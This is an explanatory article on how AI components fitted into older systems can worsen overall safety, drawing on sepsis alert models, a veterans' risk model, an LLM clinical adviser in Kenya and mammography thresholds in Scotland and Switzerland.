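# Safety failures where AI replaces part of an older system

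## How AI is fitted into an older system, and how the whole can get worse

In a hybrid pipeline, artificial intelligence (AI) does some steps of a process and an older system does the rest. Hospitals, banks, government offices and factories often adopt AI this way, putting a trained model into one step and leaving the surrounding software, equipment, rules and staff unchanged. The pipeline can fail even when the model does well on its own tests and the older parts work exactly as before.

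*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group. Staff and instruments enter vital signs and blood results into the electronic record. A fixed rule known as SIRS, a short list of warning signs with a cut-off for each, triggers an alert for patients who may have sepsis. A physician assistant, who typically covers about 200 patients in a shift, checks the patient, and treatment follows if needed. A chain like this, in which each step uses the output of the one before, is called a pipeline, whether software, machines or people do the steps. The legacy system is everything in use before AI arrives, which here means the rule, the record software and the staff's working habits.

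The hospitals were considering whether to let a risk score from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, trigger the alerts instead. The score would then be the AI component, the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Epic would be the developer and the hospital group the deployer. The moment an alert reaches the physician assistant is a handoff, a point where work, information or control passes between an AI component, an older component and a person. The transition phase would run from the score's first contact with live work until the hospitals either had a stable arrangement or gave up the score.

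### Forms of part-replacement

Organisations fit AI into older systems in five main ways.

- AI takes over one step. A risk score replaces the rule that triggers sepsis alerts, and the same staff answer them.
- AI becomes one of two readers. In breast screening, a model takes the place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram.
- AI advises a person. A model predicts from sensor records that a generator will fail, and an engineer decides whether to shut it down.
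- AI sets targets for an older controller. A model chooses the temperature a furnace should hold, and the plant's existing controller works the valves.
- An AI agent operates older tools built for people. A program based on a language model reads an invoice and fills in the same accounting screens that a clerk uses.

The ways of fitting AI into an older system differ in how much stands between a wrong output and its consequences. When AI gives advice, an engineer can ignore bad advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, urges caution where AI acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

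### Why organisations replace in parts

Cost is the plainest reason new components are so often added beside old systems that nobody has managed to retire. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in *Information Technology* (2025) that the federal government spends over $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running existing systems. In 2019 the office named ten old systems as most in need of modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. The eleven systems on its newer list are between 23 and 60 years old. These figures cover old software in general, with or without AI.

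In plants and vehicles, certification matters as much as money. Engineers certify safety-critical equipment against precise requirements, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how hard it is to write such requirements for a learned model. For instance, nobody can formally define what it means for a camera image to contain a car, so verification has to rely on testing. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure. An operator with a certified controller therefore has good reason to leave it unchanged and put the AI elsewhere.

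Caution is another reason to replace only part of a system. Software engineers have long preferred to replace a large system piece by piece while the old one keeps running. *Strangler Fig* (2024) traces the method's usual name to a vine that grows around a host tree and may eventually kill it. Microsoft's *Strangler Fig pattern* explains that replacing an entire complex system at once is a huge undertaking. The method ends when the old system is removed, but a hospital that swaps one alert rule for a score has no plan to remove the rest, so the mixture may be permanent.

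Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, examined 2,928 open-source systems that contain learned models and found that these systems still consist mostly of traditional code. They also note that developers who update or replace a model may have to adjust thresholds in the code around it. If developers forget to do this, the system can get worse even when the new model is better.

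### A better component and a worse whole

This example uses invented numbers. A fraud desk receives 1,000 cases a day, of which 50 are real frauds. An old rule flags 50 cases, and 35 of them are real frauds. Staff can review 60 cases a day, so they review every flagged case and catch 35 frauds. They miss the other 15 because the rule doesn't flag them.

The company now replaces the rule with a trained model. The model scores each case and sends those above a cut-off, called the operating threshold, to the staff. It flags 120 cases, 45 of which are frauds. It finds 90% of the frauds where the rule found 70%, so anyone who tests the two side by side will prefer it. But the staff can still review only 60 cases, and they take them in order of arrival. If the frauds are spread evenly through the day, the staff review half of the flagged cases and find about 22 of the 45 frauds.

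In general, when staff take cases as they come,

frauds caught = real frauds among the flagged cases × (reviews available ÷ cases flagged),

with the fraction capped at 1. The rule gave 35 × 1. The model gives 45 × 60/120, or 22.5. Leaving the unopened cases for tomorrow does not help, since the backlog would grow by 60 every day. Staff would have to review 94 cases a day, over half as many again as now, merely to get back to the 35 frauds they caught before the improvement.

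Any of three changes could fix this without retraining the model. The company could hire enough staff to open all 120 cases. It could sort the queue by score, so that staff open the most suspicious cases first, or it could raise the threshold until the model flags only 60 cases. How well the last two work depends on how the model ranks the cases it flags. Suppose that 42 of the 45 frauds are among its 60 highest scores.

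| Arrangement | Flagged | Real among flagged | Reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| New model, order of arrival | 120 | 45 | 60 | about 22 |
| New model, staff for 120 reviews | 120 | 45 | 120 | 45 |
| New model, sorted by score | 120 | 45 | 60 | 42 |
| New model, higher threshold | 60 | 42 | 60 | 42 |

Researchers have found the same pattern in working software. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a study of an image-captioning system, noted that better output from the components does not guarantee a better system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can harm the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain those models, and demonstrated this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. The downstream parts in both studies were software. A review desk is also limited by human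 time, and retraining does not remove that limit.

The nearest real counterpart to the fraud desk is the sepsis service. Chan and colleagues used records of 85,160 hospital stays to simulate shifts in which the physician assistant could check between 10 and 100 of 200 patients, first come, first served. With thresholds chosen for accuracy alone, the assistant missed up to 40% of the sepsis cases that the best threshold would have caught in time. Making up for that loss by adding staff would take about 67% more capacity. The simulation compared thresholds for the new scores but did not include the old SIRS rule, so it measures the effect of ignoring capacity but not whether the hospitals would have done better to keep the rule. It also relied on a clinician's estimates of how likely an assistant is to check flagged and unflagged patients.

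The same simulation casts doubt on choosing models by AUC, the standard measure. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.826, and one the researchers trained had an AUC of 0.806. Yet when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC caught 13.1% more cases on average and up to 22.8% more. AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, but a short-staffed service uses only a few of them.

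*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for intensive care, would have developers agree an alert budget with the clinical team before they train a model, so that the threshold fits what staff can handle. In a 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day, an alert rate of 5% means six alerts daily. A team that will accept only two needs a rate of 1.7%. But filling the available places exactly is not always best, because some cases reach the staff by other routes. Chan and colleagues work through a service with 20 places for 100 people, where a person asks for help with probability 0.1 if unflagged and 0.6 if flagged. Flagging the top 20 people produces 20 requests, one for each place. Flagging the top 30 produces 25, which is too many, but still does very slightly better because flagged people make up 18 of the 25 requests instead of 12 of the 20.

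Sorting a review queue by a model's score can make it worse, because the score may not measure what the reviewers need to find. *DOiT* (Hong, Lim and Kim, 2026) tested this on synthetic data for money-laundering checks, with room to review 100 accounts. When one model ranked the accounts, its top 100 included 89 true cases. A second model, better at tracing suspicious transfers between accounts, then reordered the list and lost about six or seven of them. When the original list was poor, with 39 true cases, the same reordering gained three to five. *CT0* (2026) reports a much larger failure with computer-security alerts. With room to review a quarter of the alerts, a queue sorted by a trained model kept 6.0% of the alert groups that mattered, while one sorted by simple counts kept 42.4%. The model had only alert signatures and rough counts to work from, but the result still shows that a buyer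 can't assume a learned score will beat a crude rule.

Moving one patient's scan forward also delays someone else's. Radiologists without AI usually read scans in order of arrival. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when scans flagged by an AI device are read first. In the model, patients with the condition the device looks for waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 such devices, most of them designed to look for a single condition.

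A threshold that suits one place may also fail in the next. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on a very different mix of patients, such as veterans or people in rural areas. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* studied a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. It found that to catch 90% of deaths, staff would have to review 37 of every 100 patients in the home data and 75 of every 100 in a second database. If they could review only 10 of every 100, the model would find 52% of deaths in the home data and 34% in the second database.

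Staff can also fail to recognise fraud in the cases they open, which the fraud-desk arithmetic leaves out. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a reviewer who sees a low score beside a forged signature may clear the case. CISA warns of a similar problem in plants, where operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill to run equipment without it.

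### Where the fault might lie

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, that nobody can establish by checking the parts one at a time. The company still wants to know what to fix. There are four views of where the fault lies, and each fits the fraud desk to some degree.

- The AI component is at fault: it raised 75 false alarms a day where the old rule raised 15.
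- The fault lies in a mismatched assumption, something one component takes for granted about another that is not true, because the desk's designers counted on a day's flags fitting into a day's work.
- The fault lies in the work left to people, who now face twice as many cases as they can open and have no guidance on which to leave.
- The fault lies in unassigned responsibility, since one team answered for the model, another for the desk, and nobody for the number of frauds caught.

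The choice between these views affects four disputed questions. One is whether anyone can trace a failure to the AI at all. Only the model changed, and the desk now misses about 13 more frauds a day, but more staff or a different queue would prevent the extra misses without changing the model.

Another question is whether to keep old safeguards. If the company had kept the rule running and told staff to review its 50 flags first, they would still have caught 35 frauds and had ten reviews left for cases that only the model flagged. But the company would have had to maintain two systems. The decision matters more in a plant, where an AI may steer an older controller that still has its own protective limits.

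People also disagree about whether a partly replaced process is worse than both the old process and a complete replacement. The fraud desk with its new model does worse than the old desk did, and worse than a desk redesigned around the model would. But the arithmetic in that example doesn't show that this is true in general. Breast screening with one AI reader is one of the few settings where researchers can compare a partly replaced process with both alternatives.

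The remaining dispute is whether anyone can detect the risk before it does harm. A monthly report on the model would show that it flagged 45 of 50 frauds, up from 35. Fraud cases that nobody opened would come to light weeks later, when customers complained. But a supervisor who counted the unopened cases on the first evening would have found 60.

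## The view that the AI component is at fault

The simplest explanation for these failures is that someone put a bad component into a working system. On this view, the model did not suit the organisation that bought it, and a test on local data would have kept it out of use. The view appeals to organisations because it gives them a single component to test and remove. The best evidence for it concerns Epic, which makes the sepsis score that NewYork-Presbyterian considered.

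### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, and that researchers were concerned that outsiders could see so little of how it worked.

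In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. They excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is little use by then. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the resulting AUC as 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

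With the threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged patients in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, restate this as a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases the model caught) and a predictive value of 12% (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis). Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they ignored every repeat alert.

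Clinicians did better than the model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that 60% of the patients the model missed received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert can help most when clinicians are slow to treat a patient. By these figures, clinicians were slow to treat roughly 870 patients, about a third of all the sepsis cases. The old process therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but the model flagged only 183 of those patients.

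Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to that definition learns to flag patients whom clinicians have already identified. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were also among the model's inputs.

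A later Michigan study measured how much the model's accuracy depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. According to HealthITAnalytics, the model was 87% accurate when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% with scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Guessing would give 50%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

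Epic replied to the 2021 Michigan study that a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Epic (2021) then cited an independent study in which its sepsis warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Both findings can be true, because the Michigan researchers compared scores with diagnoses and did not measure whether the alerts changed treatment.

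Results also varied widely between hospitals, as expected if the problem was a poor fit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

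### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. All four had switched their alerts from the first version to the second without changing the rest of the workflow. They kept the first version running in the background, where it scored live patients but staff didn't see the scores.

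The second version performed better than the first at every site and threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. This is about the closest anyone has come to a clean test of the view, because the hospitals changed only the component and the predictions improved. Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died.

| Health system | AUC, second version | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
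|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores in the third column show why a hospital can't copy another's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have caught more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14 but raised more false alarms. Each site needs to recalibrate the model by resetting its scores or threshold to fit local data.

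The new model still has a low predictive value. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and at Michigan 30% of the sepsis patients had already met the criteria by then. Wong and colleagues note that some rival models, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, have generally had better reported figures, while SIRS and other simple clinical scores do worse.

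By August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second.

### Local validation

If the model is at fault, the remedy is to validate it locally by testing it on the site's own patients before anyone relies on it. An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally, but Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing so.

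The Epic studies suggest that such a test needs a definition of sepsis that does not come from billing codes. The hospital should run the model silently, count only the scores that arrive before staff act, choose a threshold from the results, and then count how many alerts a day that threshold would send. Old records are not enough because, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out, moving a model from research data to live use can change its inputs and when they arrive. For example, a blood result filed under 8:00 in an old record may not have reached the ward's computer until 9:30.

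A model is harder to test once a hospital relies on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Live alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The study's definition counts an infection as suspected if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so when an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may be recorded as a true case. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small there.

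Even a model that passes can fail later, when the patients change.

### How a model decays when nobody changes it

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, uses a model to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version trained on 2016 records and used from January 2019. They applied the model with the same weights to patients' records from each December from 2016 to 2020, so any change in the results had to come from the patients and their records.

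Over the period, the share of flagged patients who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of patients with neither outcome who were flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Because the population was so large, that small rise meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

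Most of the decline comes from how the agency uses the score. The model ranks patients from 0 to 99, and several offices treat everyone at 90 or above as high risk. This cutoff labels about a tenth of veterans high risk every year, however healthy the population is.

| Per 10,000 veterans | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 999 | 999 |
| Entered hospital or died within 90 days | 376 | 297 |
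| Flagged, and entered hospital or died | 182 | 142 |
| Flagged, but did neither | 817 | 857 |

The model caught about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years. But there were fewer bad outcomes to catch, perhaps because quarantine kept people out of hospital, and it flagged just as many people. In general,

predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged.

If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the lower outcome rate alone would have lowered the predictive value to about 14.4%, accounting for nearly all of the fall.

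A model's performance can also decline because its inputs change. During the pandemic, veterans had fewer office visits and more telephone appointments. A formula that treats office visits as a sign of illness will score such a patient differently, although the patient is no healthier. Upgrading mammography equipment can likewise change the inputs to a model that analyzes breast images. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of the inputs to the veterans' model, but when they rebuilt it without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined just as much. New treatments may also change how the inputs relate to a patient's risk, but the study did not measure this.

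The decline did not show up in the usual figures. AUC and overall accuracy stayed stable. The agency also tracked the share of high-risk veterans who had a visit for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness, and that share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the proportion who neither entered hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

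A faster change affected sepsis alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that a widely used model issued more alerts in the early months of the pandemic than before it. Kolla and colleagues think the extra alerts probably disrupted care.

The veterans' study partly supports the view. The model's risk estimates for the patients it rated most at risk no longer matched their outcomes, and Kolla and colleagues recommend regular audits, with retraining after large and lasting changes. But rescaling the scores would not help the offices that use the rankings, because the same people would still be in the top tenth. Those offices would have to flag fewer people, which is a decision about how to use the model.

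### Harmful advice without measurable harm

The sepsis and veterans' studies contain little evidence of how the models' errors affected patients, but two studies of a network of Kenyan clinics followed the patients. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 it added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. When an officer pressed it, the system sent the notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displayed its advice, which the officer could use or ignore.

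For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. They rated 37 of the 115 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Officers adopted 25 of the 115 recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final notes. They did not act on the other 48.

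Some of the mistakes came from a poor fit between the model and the site, which is consistent with this view. The model took "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for fair general condition, to mean female genital circumcision. It called a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also suggested tests that the clinics did not have. Penda had tested the model before using it, but had not adapted it to Kenyan patient data or given it the national treatment guidelines.

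Yet follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. The same group then ran a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 officers to work with the AI and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, and serious errors such as a missed diagnosis.

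Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher). Six patients died and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the AI.

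There are several reasons why the model's errors and harm to patients came apart.

Officers blocked some of the bad advice but were not especially good at telling it from the good advice. They followed 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the helpful ones. Part of this difference may reflect inertia. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" that advice by leaving the notes unchanged, and the error would still have been there without the AI.

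The officers also made errors of their own, and 37% of their notes already raised a safety concern before they pressed the button. The AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 consultations, more than the 67 in which harmful advice reached the notes. A test that counted only the model's errors would leave out those 118 consultations.

Most patients in primary care recover regardless of what is in their notes, which makes harm hard to detect. If harmful advice reached 4.6% of notes, as in the audit, and caused treatment to fail in one in ten of those patients, the failure rate would rise from 2.0% to about 2.5%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the result does not show the two ways of working to be equally safe, and they mention an estimate that detecting modest differences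 in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Finally, the trial tested a different version of the adviser, AI Consult 2.0, which ran automatically, marked its concerns green, yellow or red, and had instructions to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. Its good record can't show that the first version's harmful advice hurt no patients. The studies' results may differ partly because Penda improved the component, which is what this view recommends.

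### Failures that a better model would not prevent

The view works well where a model predicts poorly and replacing it with a better one improves the predictions, as happened at the four health systems that replaced the first Epic model. It also gives hospitals a sound reason to test a model on their own patients, and to test it again when their patient population changes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) keeps local validation as one of five checks. The others cover the data and the target, how staff use the output, the capacity of later steps, and incident reporting.

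The view explains much less when a model does what its developer built it to do. Even the first Epic model is partly such a case. It predicted billed cases of sepsis at around the time clinicians acted on them, and Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. But hospitals needed warnings about patients whose sepsis nobody had yet noticed. The veterans' model likewise kept ranking patients about as well as before, while the offices that used it kept treating a tenth of them as high risk.

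Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a medical case similar to the overloaded fraud desk, in which the model's referral threshold sends specialists more patients than they can see. Comparing the model's output with patients' diagnoses would reveal nothing wrong.

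## The view that the fault lies in assumptions between components

In the case of the overloaded referral clinic, many software and safety engineers would say the fault lies between the model and the specialists. Whoever chose the threshold assumed the clinic could absorb the referrals, and nobody wrote that assumption down where the clinic could see it and object.

The idea predates the current wave of AI. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the term "system accidents" for accidents that arise from interactions among components instead of the failure of a single one. CONTROL, a process-industry magazine, quotes her warning that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* trace most software-related accidents to flawed requirements,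 including wrong assumptions about how the controlled equipment operates.

Conventional software has a partial defence against faulty assumptions between components. Wu and colleagues explain that engineers can improve a well-designed module without disrupting the modules around it, because a specification defines what the module does. Trained models seldom have such a specification. Their developers can report test-set scores, but these do not guarantee what the next component will receive.

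The older part of a hybrid pipeline also has gaps in its documentation. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) points out that much existing software depends on undocumented assumptions, which people tolerate because they can infer the missing context. For instance, a clerk may know that a supplier's name in capitals means "do not pay until Friday", but an AI agent that takes over the clerk's screens has no way to know this.

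### What teams fail to tell each other

In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) collected examples of such mismatched assumptions. They interviewed 20 practitioners who had experience with deployed models, and asked each what had gone wrong, what the consequences were, and what information would have prevented it. The interviews produced 140 examples of mismatch and 232 pieces of missing information, which they sorted into seven categories.

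| Subject of the missing information | Share | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases, and a specification of the model (tied) |
| The computers it runs on in live use | 16% | Logs and measurements from live use |
| Its task and purpose | 15% | The business goal |
| The raw data behind the training set | 10% | How, when and where someone collected it |
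| The engineers' development tools | 9% | Programming languages and libraries |
| The data it receives in live use | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data |
| The training data | 6% | How the data scientists prepared it |

In a typical mismatch, a software engineer assumes that a model can take live data as it arrives, but the data scientists cleaned every record first with code they never handed over. One interviewee moved models from one programming language to another and got strange failures because the two languages handle decimal numbers differently.

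The researchers then surveyed 31 practitioners: 16 data scientists, ten software engineers, and five people in operations or management. They had already interviewed about half of them. Respondents rated nearly everything as important, but the groups had different priorities. All 16 data scientists thought it important to share the model's evaluation results, compared with eight of the ten engineers. All ten engineers wanted test cases, as did 14 of the data scientists. All five people in operations and management wanted to know what processors and libraries the model needs, but a quarter of the data scientists and three of the engineers did not rate this as important.

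With groups this small, a gap of two or three people proves little. A discrepancy between the interviews and the survey is more informative. Missing measurements from live use caused 20 of the mismatches in the interviews, yet survey respondents rated this item "not important" more often than any other in its category. Hardly anyone from operations answered the survey. Most interviewees, when asked to suggest a colleague in operations, could not name one on their team.

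Lewis and colleagues counted a problem only if shared information would have prevented it, so their percentages show what kinds of mismatch occur but not how many failures come from mismatches.

### A software upgrade in Grampian

Breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland is a case with measurements on both sides of the interface. Two readers there examine each mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration.

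Researchers from the local health service, the University of Aberdeen and the developer Kheiron Medical Technologies ran Kheiron's model, Mia, on 55,916 mammograms from 2016 to 2019. These were old images, so the results affected no patients. Mia gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron supplied a recall threshold of 0.1117.

At that threshold Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, whereas the service recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but its scores on these images were too high for the threshold. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including the one that made Grampian's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on those particular machines.

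The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local mammograms, which the company used to set a new threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, a sudden jump in the recall rate on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Mia had not changed, but information stored in the image files showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the mammography machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

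With the threshold fixed at 0.2938, Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new, roughly a threefold rise. The human first readers' monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so the new images had no noticeable effect on how often they recalled patients.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new, and Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%.

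| Reader, on 45,444 test mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers caught, of 303 found by screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

Recalibration meant about 16,000 fewer women were recalled, but it missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. At the new thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after both readers have judged the mammogram clear.

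A live service would have felt the mismatch in arbitration. As an illustration, suppose that Mia replaces one of the two readers and that the remaining reader recalls 500 of every 10,000 women, the service's usual rate. If one reader recalls *a* women and the other recalls *b*, then

fewest possible disagreements = the difference between *a* and *b*,

which happens only when the longer list includes everyone on the shorter one. At the preset threshold, Mia recalls 4,830 women, so the two readers disagree on at least 4,330. After recalibration the minimum is 1,300 − 500, or 800.

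For every 10,000 women, giving one reader's work to Mia saves 10,000 readings, but arbitration would require at least 4,330 readings in the first case and 800 in the second. Some of that arbitration is not new, since two human readers also disagree at times. The upgrade would have been harder to plan for because, with the threshold at 0.2938, the minimum number of disagreements per 10,000 women would have risen from 330–820 to 1,880–3,360 on the day a technician updated a machine.

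The case fits the view well. The mammography machines met the health service's quality standards, and Mia had the European CE mark. The mismatched assumption was that a score means the same thing whichever software version produced the image. Someone who blames the component could say that Mia should have handled the upgrade, since the human readers did. That is fair, but a hospital that owns the less robust model still needs to know which upgrades will disrupt it.

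The project led to GEMINI, a live trial of Mia, according to *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*. Google's mammography model also needed a new threshold when it ran on live cases at 12 British sites, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports.

### One threshold for several machines

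The machines in Grampian were all the same make and model, but a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen uses several makes. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model on 22,673 of the programme's mammograms, taken on Siemens, Philips and GE machines. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The single threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms was 23. The researchers then looked for the best threshold on each machine.

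| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers missed at its own threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

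Of the 16 cancers that the common threshold would have missed, 12 were on Philips images, though its overall result of 99 cancers flagged out of 115 looks tolerable. Separate thresholds cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, which is still twice the 6.3% that the programme's radiologists now discuss in consensus meetings.

Even with separate thresholds, the model still missed about a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machine. This part of the failure lay in the component itself. A company executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few Philips images. They suggest that a programme may have to stop using a model on some machines. The model's licence covered all three makes, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores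 differed so much.

The study included few cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they tested them on, so the separate thresholds probably performed better in the study than they would on new patients.

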